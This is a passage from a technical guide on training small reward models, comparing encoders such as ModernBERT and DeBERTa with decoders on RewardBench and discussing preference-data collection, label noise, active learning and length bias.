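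Within a family, the larger encoder usually makes a better reward model. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, trained the base and large sizes of DeBERTa-v3 on the same preference data. On held-out pairs of summaries, the large model was 72.2% accurate and the base model 66.8%, according to the documentation for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base*. On held-out WebGPT comparisons, which are pairs of answers to factual questions, they were 61.1% and 59.1% accurate. Gains may be smaller beyond the large size. Shtopko and colleagues cite the Ettin family of encoders, in which going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters added only 0.8 points on GLUE.

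### Three ways to get a preference from an encoder

An encoder produces a vector for each token, and several methods can turn those vectors into a preference. Pan (2025) tried three of these methods with ModernBERT in *Tiny Reward Models*.

The scoring head is usually put on one pooled vector, either the start token's vector or the average of all the token vectors. Pan calls the results "suboptimal" but gives no figures. She also describes this setup as a classifier, so her finding may not apply to a scoring head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

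Another way is to label every token 1 in a preferred answer and 0 in a rejected one, so a 300-token answer provides 300 training labels instead of one. Pan took the idea from process reward models, which give each step of a solution its own grade. Here, however, every token in an answer gets the same label, so an answer rejected because of one wrong number gets a 0 on its correct words too. This version also did poorly.

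The version that worked was a fill-in-the-blank question. The encoder reads an instruction and both answers, labeled "Choice 0" and "Choice 1", followed by the words "The better option is choice" and a hidden token. The encoder predicts that token, and training makes the digit of the preferred answer more probable. ModernBERT learned to fill in blanks during pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, and this design reuses the layer that does so, whereas a scoring head starts from random weights. DeBERTa-v3 would benefit less, because it learned to detect replaced tokens.

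Pan writes that this design "significantly outperformed" the alternatives, but again gives no figures. The design also gave the encoder both answers at once, which is possible with a pooled head too. Her comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the blank from the effect of seeing the two answers together.

### Tiny Reward Models

Pan trained encoders for three kinds of prompt in the first RewardBench: open-ended chat, reasoning (mathematics and code), and safety, where the better response may be to refuse a harmful request. In most of her experiments, she trained a separate encoder for each kind, but she also trained one ModernBERT-large on all the data together. For some models, she froze the lower layers or used DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

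She compared them with three existing scorers, including OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023).

| Scorer | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| ModernBERT-base specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| ModernBERT-large, one for all | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
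| Llama3-SteerLM-RM (decoder) | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The best result is in reasoning, where a 400-million-parameter encoder slightly outscored a decoder 175 times its size. The large specialists' average score also matched that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading general model in 2024.

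Most of that success depended on specialisation. The single large model averaged almost 11 points less than the three large specialists, and even the specialists with 150 million parameters beat it. Pan also averaged the specialists' weights to make one general model, but that model did not perform well in every domain. A project that uses specialists must first sort its prompts by domain. RewardBench's prompts are already sorted, so its scores do not reflect sorting errors. Sorting is less of a problem for a product with a narrow purpose, such as checking code.

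Chat was the specialists' weakest domain. Pan suggests that decoders have an advantage here because many have already been fine-tuned on conversations. When she trained the encoder for one pass on OpenAssistant's conversations before reward training, its chat accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%. This step takes little compute and is worth trying for anyone using ModernBERT for general conversation.

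The averages also differ slightly from official RewardBench scores. The official score weights four categories equally, including ordinary chat and difficult chat. Pan merged those two, so chat counts for a third of her average instead of half. This helped the specialists, whose weakest domain was chat.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The official test gives a reward model one answer at a time and compares the scores afterward. Pan shows the model both answers together, and acknowledges that her figures are therefore not directly comparable with official ones. Seeing both answers probably makes the task easier. If two programs differ in a single line, a model that reads both can find that line and judge it, instead of having to notice the error without knowing where to look. Code makes up 69% of RewardBench's reasoning examples, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base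 Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025).

A comparison model gives no score for a single answer. Ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders to check for position bias. The same is true of a language model that judges pairs. The verdicts may also form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which cannot happen when each answer is scored separately.

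The extra reading offsets much of the compute saved by using a small network. If each answer with its prompt has 512 tokens, each comparison covers about 1,024. Making 56 comparisons among eight answers with ModernBERT-large then takes about 3.9 × 10¹³ operations. Scoring the eight answers separately takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 6.6 × 10¹³ with an 8-billion-parameter one.

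Picking only the best answer takes fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven, or 14 if each pair is judged in both orders, so a comparison model suits best-of-N fairly well. It also suits labeling pairs for DPO. A policy gradient needs a number for every answer, which could be the share of comparisons that the answer wins. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer would take only eight comparisons, but several good answers might beat the reference and become hard to tell apart.

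### Adding hand-built features

Oprea and Bâra kept the usual design, with one score per answer, and gave the scoring head more information. They computed four features of each answer: its length, a toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. If $h$ is the encoder's pooled vector and $f$ the list of features, the score is

$$r = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

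where training sets the weights $w$, $\phi$ and $\psi$. The last term combines the features with the encoder's vector, so that a refusal can count in an answer's favour in one context and against it in another.

They tested ten models on HH-RLHF. The best was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, whose pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83% with the features. Adding them one at a time gave smaller gains:

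| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

The other nine models gained 7 to 9 points each. The best model's starting accuracy may be inflated, because OpenAssistant had already trained it on HH-RLHF. That earlier training would not explain why Microsoft's plain DeBERTa-v3-base improved from 66% to 74%.

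An 11-point gain from four simple features is still surprising. The preferred texts in HH-RLHF are only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones, yet adding length alone raised accuracy by 3 points. If the dataset's labels are as noisy as InstructGPT's, 83% is also close to the highest accuracy any model could reach. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Features also carry risks when a policy trains against the score. A policy can make its answers more similar to the prompt by repeating it, and can learn the preferred length without improving what it writes. The toxicity and similarity features may need separate models, which would have to run on every answer. Features seem safer for filtering data or choosing among finished answers, where no policy is learning to exploit them.

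### Encoders and decoders on the same tests

An older encoder that scores answers one at a time can do worse than guessing on reasoning. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large scored 38.5%, so it must have been responding to something more common in wrong answers. Its listed training data consisted of summaries, WebGPT comparisons, synthetic instructions and HH-RLHF, none of which is mainly about mathematics or code. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa models reached more than 99.8% accuracy on the synthetic instructions, and the developers suspected that a surface pattern revealed which answers were preferred.

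RewardBench 2 is harder. In August 2026, the developer of the small DeBERTa scorer trained on UltraFeedback ran it on the official test, and the model's documentation calls the result "the floor". The run did show how little hardware an encoder needs, since scoring the answers to all 1,865 prompts took 78 minutes on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

None of the 21 top-scoring models that Malik and colleagues list for RewardBench 2 is an encoder. The Skywork-Reward-V2 decoders in that list, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, score between 74.7 and 84.1. They are at least seven times as large as the largest encoders discussed here, and they learned from far more preference data.

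The smallest Skywork model, a decoder of similar size, is a better comparison. It scored 85.2 on the first RewardBench by reading each answer alone, while Pan's specialists reached 86.4 using three separate models and access to both answers. The two averages weight the categories differently, but they provide no evidence that an encoder is more accurate than a decoder of about the same size.

Oprea and Bâra's text-only results favour encoders somewhat more. DeBERTa-v3-large reached 72%, compared with 70% for Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter decoder, and 69% for OpenAssistant's 6.9-billion-parameter decoder. Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, which had no earlier preference training, reached 66%, while two reward models built on GPT-2 Large scored 62% and 64%. But all these decoders date from 2024 or earlier, and the models had learned from different preference data before the experiment.

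### How much the starting model matters

Ahrabian and colleagues measured how the choice of starting decoder affects the reward model. They trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a small dataset of human judgements, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They then tested the resulting reward models on the first RewardBench. They treated Llama as the default choice because more than half of the top 30 models on that test at the time used some version of Llama 3.

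They trained each model in two ways. One used preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. The other used regression to predict people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and coherence, and took a weighted sum of the predictions as the score.

| Size and training method | Llama | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion, pairs | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
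| 3 to 6 billion, pairs | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| Over 6 billion, pairs | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |
| Under 3 billion, ratings | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion, ratings | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| Over 6 billion, ratings | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |

Part of the largest gain comes from size, because the Gemma model has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model. But Qwen2.5 1.5B is only a quarter larger than the Llama model and scored 11 points higher with both methods.

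The Bradley–Terry scores are low, and several models with at least 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing. This suggests that many models learned little from one pass over a small dataset, so differences between starting models may partly reflect how quickly they learned. With ratings of the same answers, most models scored much higher, and the choice of model generally mattered less.

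Malik and colleagues used far more data, training decoders on 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project, 80,000 from an earlier Skywork dataset, or both. The table shows RewardBench 2 scores for the best run of each combination.

| Starting model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

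When trained on both datasets, these three starting models differ by up to 5 points in score. Combining the datasets instead of using only the Tulu pairs raised scores by 3 to 10 points, depending on the model. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.1, only about 3 points more than the one with 8 billion. For a small team, better data and a good choice of starting model are much cheaper ways to gain a few points than using a model about nine times as large.

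A starting model's strengths in particular domains carry over to the reward model. On mathematics, the reward model built on Qwen 7B scored 71.6, while the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9. Similarly, Ahrabian and colleagues could predict which starting models would do well from their size, two coding scores, a safety score and a score for following instructions.

Both studies found that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions makes a better reward model than the raw version. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning raised the score by 8 points for Llama and 5 points for Qwen. The results differ for the later stages of training. Ahrabian and colleagues scored the Tulu model at 84.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues scored the same three versions at 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. The decline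 that Ahrabian and colleagues found may come from their small dataset or their use of regression, so there is little reason to avoid a model that has completed all the stages.

### Architecture, pretraining and preference data

Preference data has the clearest effect. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer2 with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it scored 68.7 on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss on 350,000 pairs, and it scored 88.9. The two teams used different training settings, but the 20-point difference is larger than any gain Ahrabian and colleagues got by switching models within a size group, and large enough to explain much of the gap between the older encoders and recent decoders.

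Pretraining, including later instruction tuning, accounts for differences of roughly 3 to 14 points among decoders. The improvement in Pan's chat specialist suggests that encoders also benefit from such training.

The evidence on architecture is the weakest. OpenAssistant trained two encoders, DeBERTa-v3-large and ELECTRA-large, on the same preference data. Both had been pretrained to detect replaced tokens. DeBERTa led by 3.6 points on summaries and 1.8 on WebGPT comparisons. Its distance terms may have helped, but the two encoders had also been pretrained on different text. None of these studies trained a modern encoder and a modern decoder of equal size on the same large set of preferences, so there is no good reason yet to expect either design to be more accurate.

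Accuracy tests don't measure how well a reward model suits the policy it will train. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models worked best when they came from the same line of models as the policy. An encoder never comes from the policy's line, but they tested only decoders, so an encoder might behave differently. They also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they started from. An encoder may avoid this bias because it doesn't write text.

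For general conversation, the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork decoder is the best starting point, because it already works and further training on a project's own pairs can adapt it. ModernBERT-large suits projects with long texts, code or very little memory. DeBERTa-v3-large is still a reasonable choice for short English texts, especially with the new attention code. All three take little enough compute that a project can train them on the same pairs and compare them on the task itself.

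## Collecting preference data on a small budget

A small team cannot collect 26 million preference pairs, but good labels can make up for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven tests. The averages ranged from 44.8 to 69.4, and larger datasets did not always produce higher scores. The model trained on 300,000 pairs about code averaged 65.0, while the one trained on a general set of 80,000 pairs averaged 68.9.

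### People, models or both

AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) estimates the cost of producing ten public datasets from their token counts. At the GPT-4o prices it uses, judging one UltraFeedback pair costs about 0.2 cents and writing its two answers about 0.5 cents. The 60,700 pairs in the run described earlier would cost about $450, including the answers, compared with at least $18,000 for human labels alone.

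The difference in quality depends on the kind of question. Liu and colleagues used several methods to relabel pairs that people had already labeled carefully. The table shows how often the new labels matched the originals. "Objective" pairs mostly concern facts, mathematics or code, and "subjective" ones depend more on taste.

| Second labeler | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
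| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People working unaided did worse than people and models together, especially on objective pairs. However, the original labelers had used search engines and language models, so the comparison favours methods that resemble theirs.

The information and tools that labelers have also matter. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 and added pairs checked by labelers, who always made the final decision. When the labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4, a gain small enough to be chance. It rose to 72.1 when they also saw a description of what a good answer to that prompt needed, and to 74.2 when they could look up facts and have a model run code.

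A small project can copy most of this. A language model can draft a few criteria for each prompt and check the facts, and a person can then choose the better response. Liu and colleagues' labelers spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70.

Labelers also need to agree on what they are looking for. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as formatting. Written criteria reduce such conflicts but also suppress minority tastes, which is usually acceptable for a product with a known audience.

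### Prompts and the answers to compare

The prompts should resemble those the reward model will score in use. Of the 39 datasets, the one with the lowest average, 44.8, contained only harmful requests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on it scored 51.3% on the first RewardBench, about the same as guessing. Real requests from the product are the obvious source. Some of them should go into a test set before labeling starts, and no prompt should appear in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues also removed every training pair whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

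The two answers in a pair should differ enough for a labeler to tell which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, notes that overly similar pairs can make labels noisy and expensive. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the true scores differ by 0.2, a labeler picks the better answer 55% of the time, and two labelers agree only 50.5% of the time. At a difference of 3, nearly everyone picks the better answer, but a half-trained model can probably pick it too. Liu and colleagues' labelers discarded pairs they could not rank, such as two answers that asked the user the same question in different words.

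The best possible reward model can depend on which answers are compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens whenever no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers come from a policy that usually writes B, most pairs are A–B and B–C, and the fitted scores put A first and C last. If the policy usually writes C, most pairs are B–C and C–A, and A comes last. This is one reason to draw answers from the policy that the reward model will score, though it doesn't show that these on-policy pairs also produce a better policy.

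*Reviving The Classics* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of the Bradley–Terry model in which a labeler compares answers to two different prompts. Ordinary comparisons, where both answers share a prompt, don't determine how the zero point for one prompt's scores relates to another's. Cross-prompt comparisons would, which would help a reward model used to filter data across prompts. However, it is hard to judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation, so cross-prompt comparisons are best kept to projects that need them.

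### Ratings or rankings

Labelers can either compare two answers or rate each one separately. Five answers to a prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs, so collecting ratings may be cheaper. But the two methods often produce different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same answers, using a scale of 1 to 7 for the ratings and allowing "equal" in the comparisons.

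The ratings and the direct verdicts matched in only 40.6% of 500 human comparisons. Most mismatches were a tie under one method and a winner under the other, but in 14.2% of all comparisons the two methods picked opposite winners. When both methods picked a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. GPT-3.5, which labeled 42,000 pairs in the same two ways, was no more consistent.

Ties are a problem for ratings because the usual Bradley–Terry loss cannot use tied pairs. People's ratings tied on 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for their direct comparisons.

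Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the chosen answer beat one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, the win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model had a slight lead. Each labeling method therefore looked better when the evaluation used the same method.

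Direct comparison is the natural choice for best-of-N or policy training, where the reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt. Ratings are suitable for filtering across prompts, and they can provide more information per answer if they cover several qualities, as in HelpSteer2. A project that plans to report head-to-head win rates should collect comparisons.

### What ten times as many pairs buys

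The clearest measurement of how the amount of preference data affects a reward model comes from *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2026), a paper on text generation by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues. For their experiments, they trained strong reward models on all the training pairs in a dataset and weak ones on a random tenth, then tested both on the same held-out pairs.

| Dataset | Trained on 10% | Trained on all | Gain |
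|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 69.5% | 76.2% | 6.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 62.4% | 70.2% | 7.8 |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 77.9% | 85.6% | 7.7 |
| Argilla | 82.5% | 92.3% | 9.8 |

The average gain is 8 points. If each doubling of the data raises accuracy by the same amount, that amount is about 2.4 points. Going from 1,000 pairs to 2,000 would then raise accuracy as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, at a fiftieth of the cost.

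Part of the gain may come from longer training. Berdoz and colleagues used the same batch size and two passes over the data in every run, so the weak models received a tenth as many updates. For a dataset of 60,700 pairs, that would be roughly 170 instead of 1,700. A learning rate chosen for the small dataset might have narrowed the gap. The figures also come from single runs, so differences between datasets mean little.

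A team that has labeled 2,000 pairs can estimate how much additional labels would help by training reward models on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of them and comparing accuracy. If the last doubling added less than a percentage point, more labels of the same kind are probably not worth the money. A larger dataset may still be useful, though, because dataset size also limits how much a policy can gain from optimising against the reward model.

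### The ceiling set by noisy labels

An accuracy of 70% on HH-RLHF, like InstructGPT's figures, is better than it looks, because some of the test labels are wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, and the model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

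If a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that is right 80% of the time will agree with the labels 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time.

| Labels flipped | Measured, if truly 80% | Measured, if truly 90% | Measured, if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| 16% | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| 25% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

Noise also shrinks the measured difference between two models to $1-2e$ times its true size, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 5, and detecting it takes about four times as many test pairs.

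Two people can estimate $e$ by independently labeling the same couple of hundred pairs. If each makes random mistakes at rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers corresponds to an error rate of 16%. If HH-RLHF's labels are equally noisy, the accuracies of 62.4% and 70.2% that Berdoz and colleagues measured on it correspond to true accuracies of about 68% and 80%.

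Other measurements of agreement fall in a similar range. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, people without AI tools matched the carefully checked labels on 76% to 81% of pairs. On another set of human-labeled pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time, and the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed 81.2% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between one person and the majority of three others, but they allowed ties and gave half credit when only one side called a tie, so the formula doesn't apply to their figure.

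The formula assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the model's. If labelers favour long answers and the model has learned to do the same, both make the same mistakes, and measured accuracy can exceed true accuracy.

Repeated labels are most useful in the test set. If each labeler is wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three independent labelers is wrong 16% of the time, which raises the ceiling on measured accuracy from 75% to 84%. Tripling the labels on 500 test pairs takes 1,000 more labels, which cost $300 to $670 at the prices given earlier. Experiments with stored embeddings have measured how the same noise affects training.

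### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was curated

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what careful labeling adds. They started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or answers written by language models, and set out to find which labels to trust. The first stage had eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. People label a set of pairs with the criteria and tools described above. These are the "gold" labels.
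2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tests it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair, a search retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieves eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer and fewer if it chose correctly. A correct choice with 70% confidence brings in three, and one with 95% confidence brings in one.
4. Several language models vote on the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their instructions as examples.

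Fewer than 20 people did the labeling over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week.

The second stage needed no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the gold pairs. One filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed.

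This left 26 million pairs. The models trained on them had the following averages over the seven tests:

| Starting model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

A model trained on all the public datasets together, without curation, averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset and below even the smallest Skywork model. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, a 70-billion-parameter model.

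The human labels seem to account for much of the difference. After eight rounds of the first stage, a model trained on the original labels scored 72.2. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but without human examples, raised this to 74.2. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels it judged wrong and kept those pairs. But the language models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and today's stronger judges might need less guidance.

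Liu and colleagues also propose a $50,000 budget for 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million automatic checks, at assumed prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per AI label and $0.01 per check. The human and AI labels alone would use up the whole sum. At the same prices, $5,000 would buy 5,000 human labels, 30,000 guided AI labels and 100,000 checks. No experiment shows how well the method works at that scale, and Liu and colleagues recommend on the order of 100,000 human labels.

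A cheaper option is to use a published reward model to flag suspicious labels and have people review them. The review matters because when Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 to decide which labels to reverse, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals.

### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are expensive and unlabeled pairs are plentiful, a project can try to label only the informative ones, a practice called active learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, explains the approach that Shen and colleagues take, which borrows from the classical theory of experiment design. It treats the score as $r = w \cdot \phi$, a scoring head with weights $w$ applied to an answer's embedding $\phi$. For a pair whose embeddings differ by $d$ and whose predicted preference probability is $p$, the label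 adds

$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

to a matrix called the Fisher information. The method picks the set of pairs that makes the determinant of the total as large as possible, which makes the range of plausible weights $w$ as small as possible.

The factor $p(1-p)$ favors uncertain pairs, since it is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95% sure. The other factor favors pairs whose answers differ a lot, in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers and the model is undecided on three pairs, with embedding differences (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Labeling the first and third pairs gives a determinant of 1, while labeling the first two gives 0 because neither provides information about the second weight.

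Another criterion is information gain, which measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's weights. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), computing information gain requires sampling many plausible versions of the model, which restricted earlier work to small models such as linear ones. A scoring head on a frozen network is also a small model, so a project could train ten heads on different random samples of its labels and look for pairs on which they disagree.

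Disagreement between heads is a better guide to which pairs to label than uncertainty alone. Suppose half the heads give answer A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and a label would help show which half is right. If every head gives it 50%, the average is the same, but the two answers are probably about equally good and the label would mostly be noise.

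Both methods depend on the embeddings. If training later changes the whole network, pairs that looked informative at the start may no longer be. Liu and colleagues' search for pairs similar to the reward model's mistakes avoids the mathematics and works with any network, but their experiments don't show how much the search itself helped. The safest approach is therefore to choose half of a new batch at random and half by the criterion, then compare reward models trained on each half. The test set should always be a random sample, because pairs chosen for being difficult would make any model look worse than it is.

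### Getting more from few labels

Another way to save labels is to get more training examples from each one. GFRIEND, a method by Zhao and colleagues, does this by training a judge on several written judgements of each pair of responses. It marks each judgement as strong or weak based on how confident the model was in the judgement's words. When training compares a correct judgement with an incorrect one, the comparison counts more if both are strong than if both are weak. With the weighting constant set to 1, for example, the weights would be 4.0 and 2.1, respectively.

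Zhao and colleagues tested GFRIEND on medical questions, using 3,000 preference pairs for training and 500 for testing. It was 83% accurate, compared with 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs. When both were trained on 3,000 general preference pairs and tested on the original RewardBench, GFRIEND reached 80.4% and the Bradley–Terry model 61.2%.

These gains may be overstated. The Bradley–Terry model scored 46.7% on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on a safety dataset, which is worse than guessing, so something probably went wrong in its training. In a separate test, GFRIEND reached 84% accuracy with both multiple judgements and weighting, but removing either one reduced accuracy to 66% to 68%, no better than the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4o also scored 81% on the medical questions without any additional training, and with only 500 test pairs, its difference from GFRIEND could be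 due to chance. Anyone with 3,000 pairs in a specialised field should first test how well a current general model judges them.

Fan and colleagues trained reward models without any labels. They cut mathematical web pages into 1,536-token passages and used the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt and the rest as the preferred answer. The rejected answers were the endings of other passages in the same batch, so a batch of 32 passages gave 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. Training on 11 million tokens of this text raised the RewardBench 2 score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 7.7 points, and its mathematics score by up to 16.1.

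The gain depended on how hard the pairs were. It was only 1.0 point with batches of 8 passages, and only 0.8 points when passages had to begin and end at sentence boundaries, apparently because each batch then mixed unrelated pages, which made the wrong endings easy to spot. All these gains are the highest values reached during training, so they are somewhat higher than a user could expect.

The resulting scorers were still weak. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25, and the best one, built on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 57.0. Training would also take a 3-billion-parameter model roughly 15 hours on an A100 at the speed assumed earlier if it processes each of the 32 prompts with each of the 32 endings, because this turns 11 million tokens of text into about 350 million tokens to process.

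Training on web text may be more useful as preparation for training on labeled data. When Fan and colleagues trained the plain Llama model on a mixture of ordinary preference datasets, its RewardBench 2 score rose by 6.5 points. The gain was 10.4 points for the model already trained on web text, but 13.1 points for Meta's instruction-tuned version, which anyone can download. Web text is therefore mainly useful for networks that have no instruction-tuned version. These include most encoders, although Fan and colleagues tested only decoders.

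### Length bias

Preferred answers are often longer than rejected ones. The table gives average lengths from Fan and colleagues' token counts.

| Dataset | Labels from | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | AI | 280 tokens | 211 tokens |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 174 tokens | 89 tokens |
| HelpSteer | People | 116 tokens | 89 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | People | 82 tokens | 74 tokens |

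The length gap alone does not prove that the labels are biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail. The gap also appears in human labels. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, whether people or GPT-3.5 compared them, but they had limited every answer to 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to use any feature that predicts the label, whatever the reason. If the longer answer wins in 65% of pairs, a model based only on which answer is longer minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.62 higher, since σ(0.62) = 0.65. This does little harm on a test set with the same bias, but a policy trained against the scores can gain those 0.62 points by adding words without improving the content. AI labels make the problem worse in one respect, because a single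 judge model applies the same bias to every pair, whereas different people's biases may partly cancel out.

Small scorers are especially prone to rely on appearance. RM-Bench tests this with pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. In its easy version the correct answer also has the more polished style, and in its hard version the wrong one does. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

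| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 2, 27 billion | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.1% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 86.5% |

With better data, the smallest new model beat an older model 45 times its size on the hard version, but it was still barely better than guessing when the incorrect response had the better style.

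The first check on a new dataset is how often the longer answer won, which takes one line of code to count. If the share is well above half, a person can read a sample of those pairs and judge whether the extra length was useful. If it was mostly padding, one remedy is to drop pairs at random from those the longer answer won until it wins half the time. In a set of 10,000 pairs where the longer answer won 6,500, this would keep all 3,500 pairs that the shorter answer won and 3,500 of the others. If accuracy rises 2.4 points with each doubling of the data, losing 3,000 pairs would lower it by a little over one point. The measured drop may be larger if the test set keeps the old imbalance, because the new model can no longer gain points by favouring length, so the test pairs need to be balanced in the same way.

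## Training only part of the network

In the earlier estimate, the 8-billion-parameter decoder needed 128 gigabytes, of which 112 held gradients, 32-bit copies of the weights and Adam's running averages. A weight that stays fixed during training needs none of these, so freezing most of the network makes it possible to train a much larger reward model on a small graphics card. Freezing saves less computation than memory, and the amount depends on which layers are frozen.

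### How LoRA works

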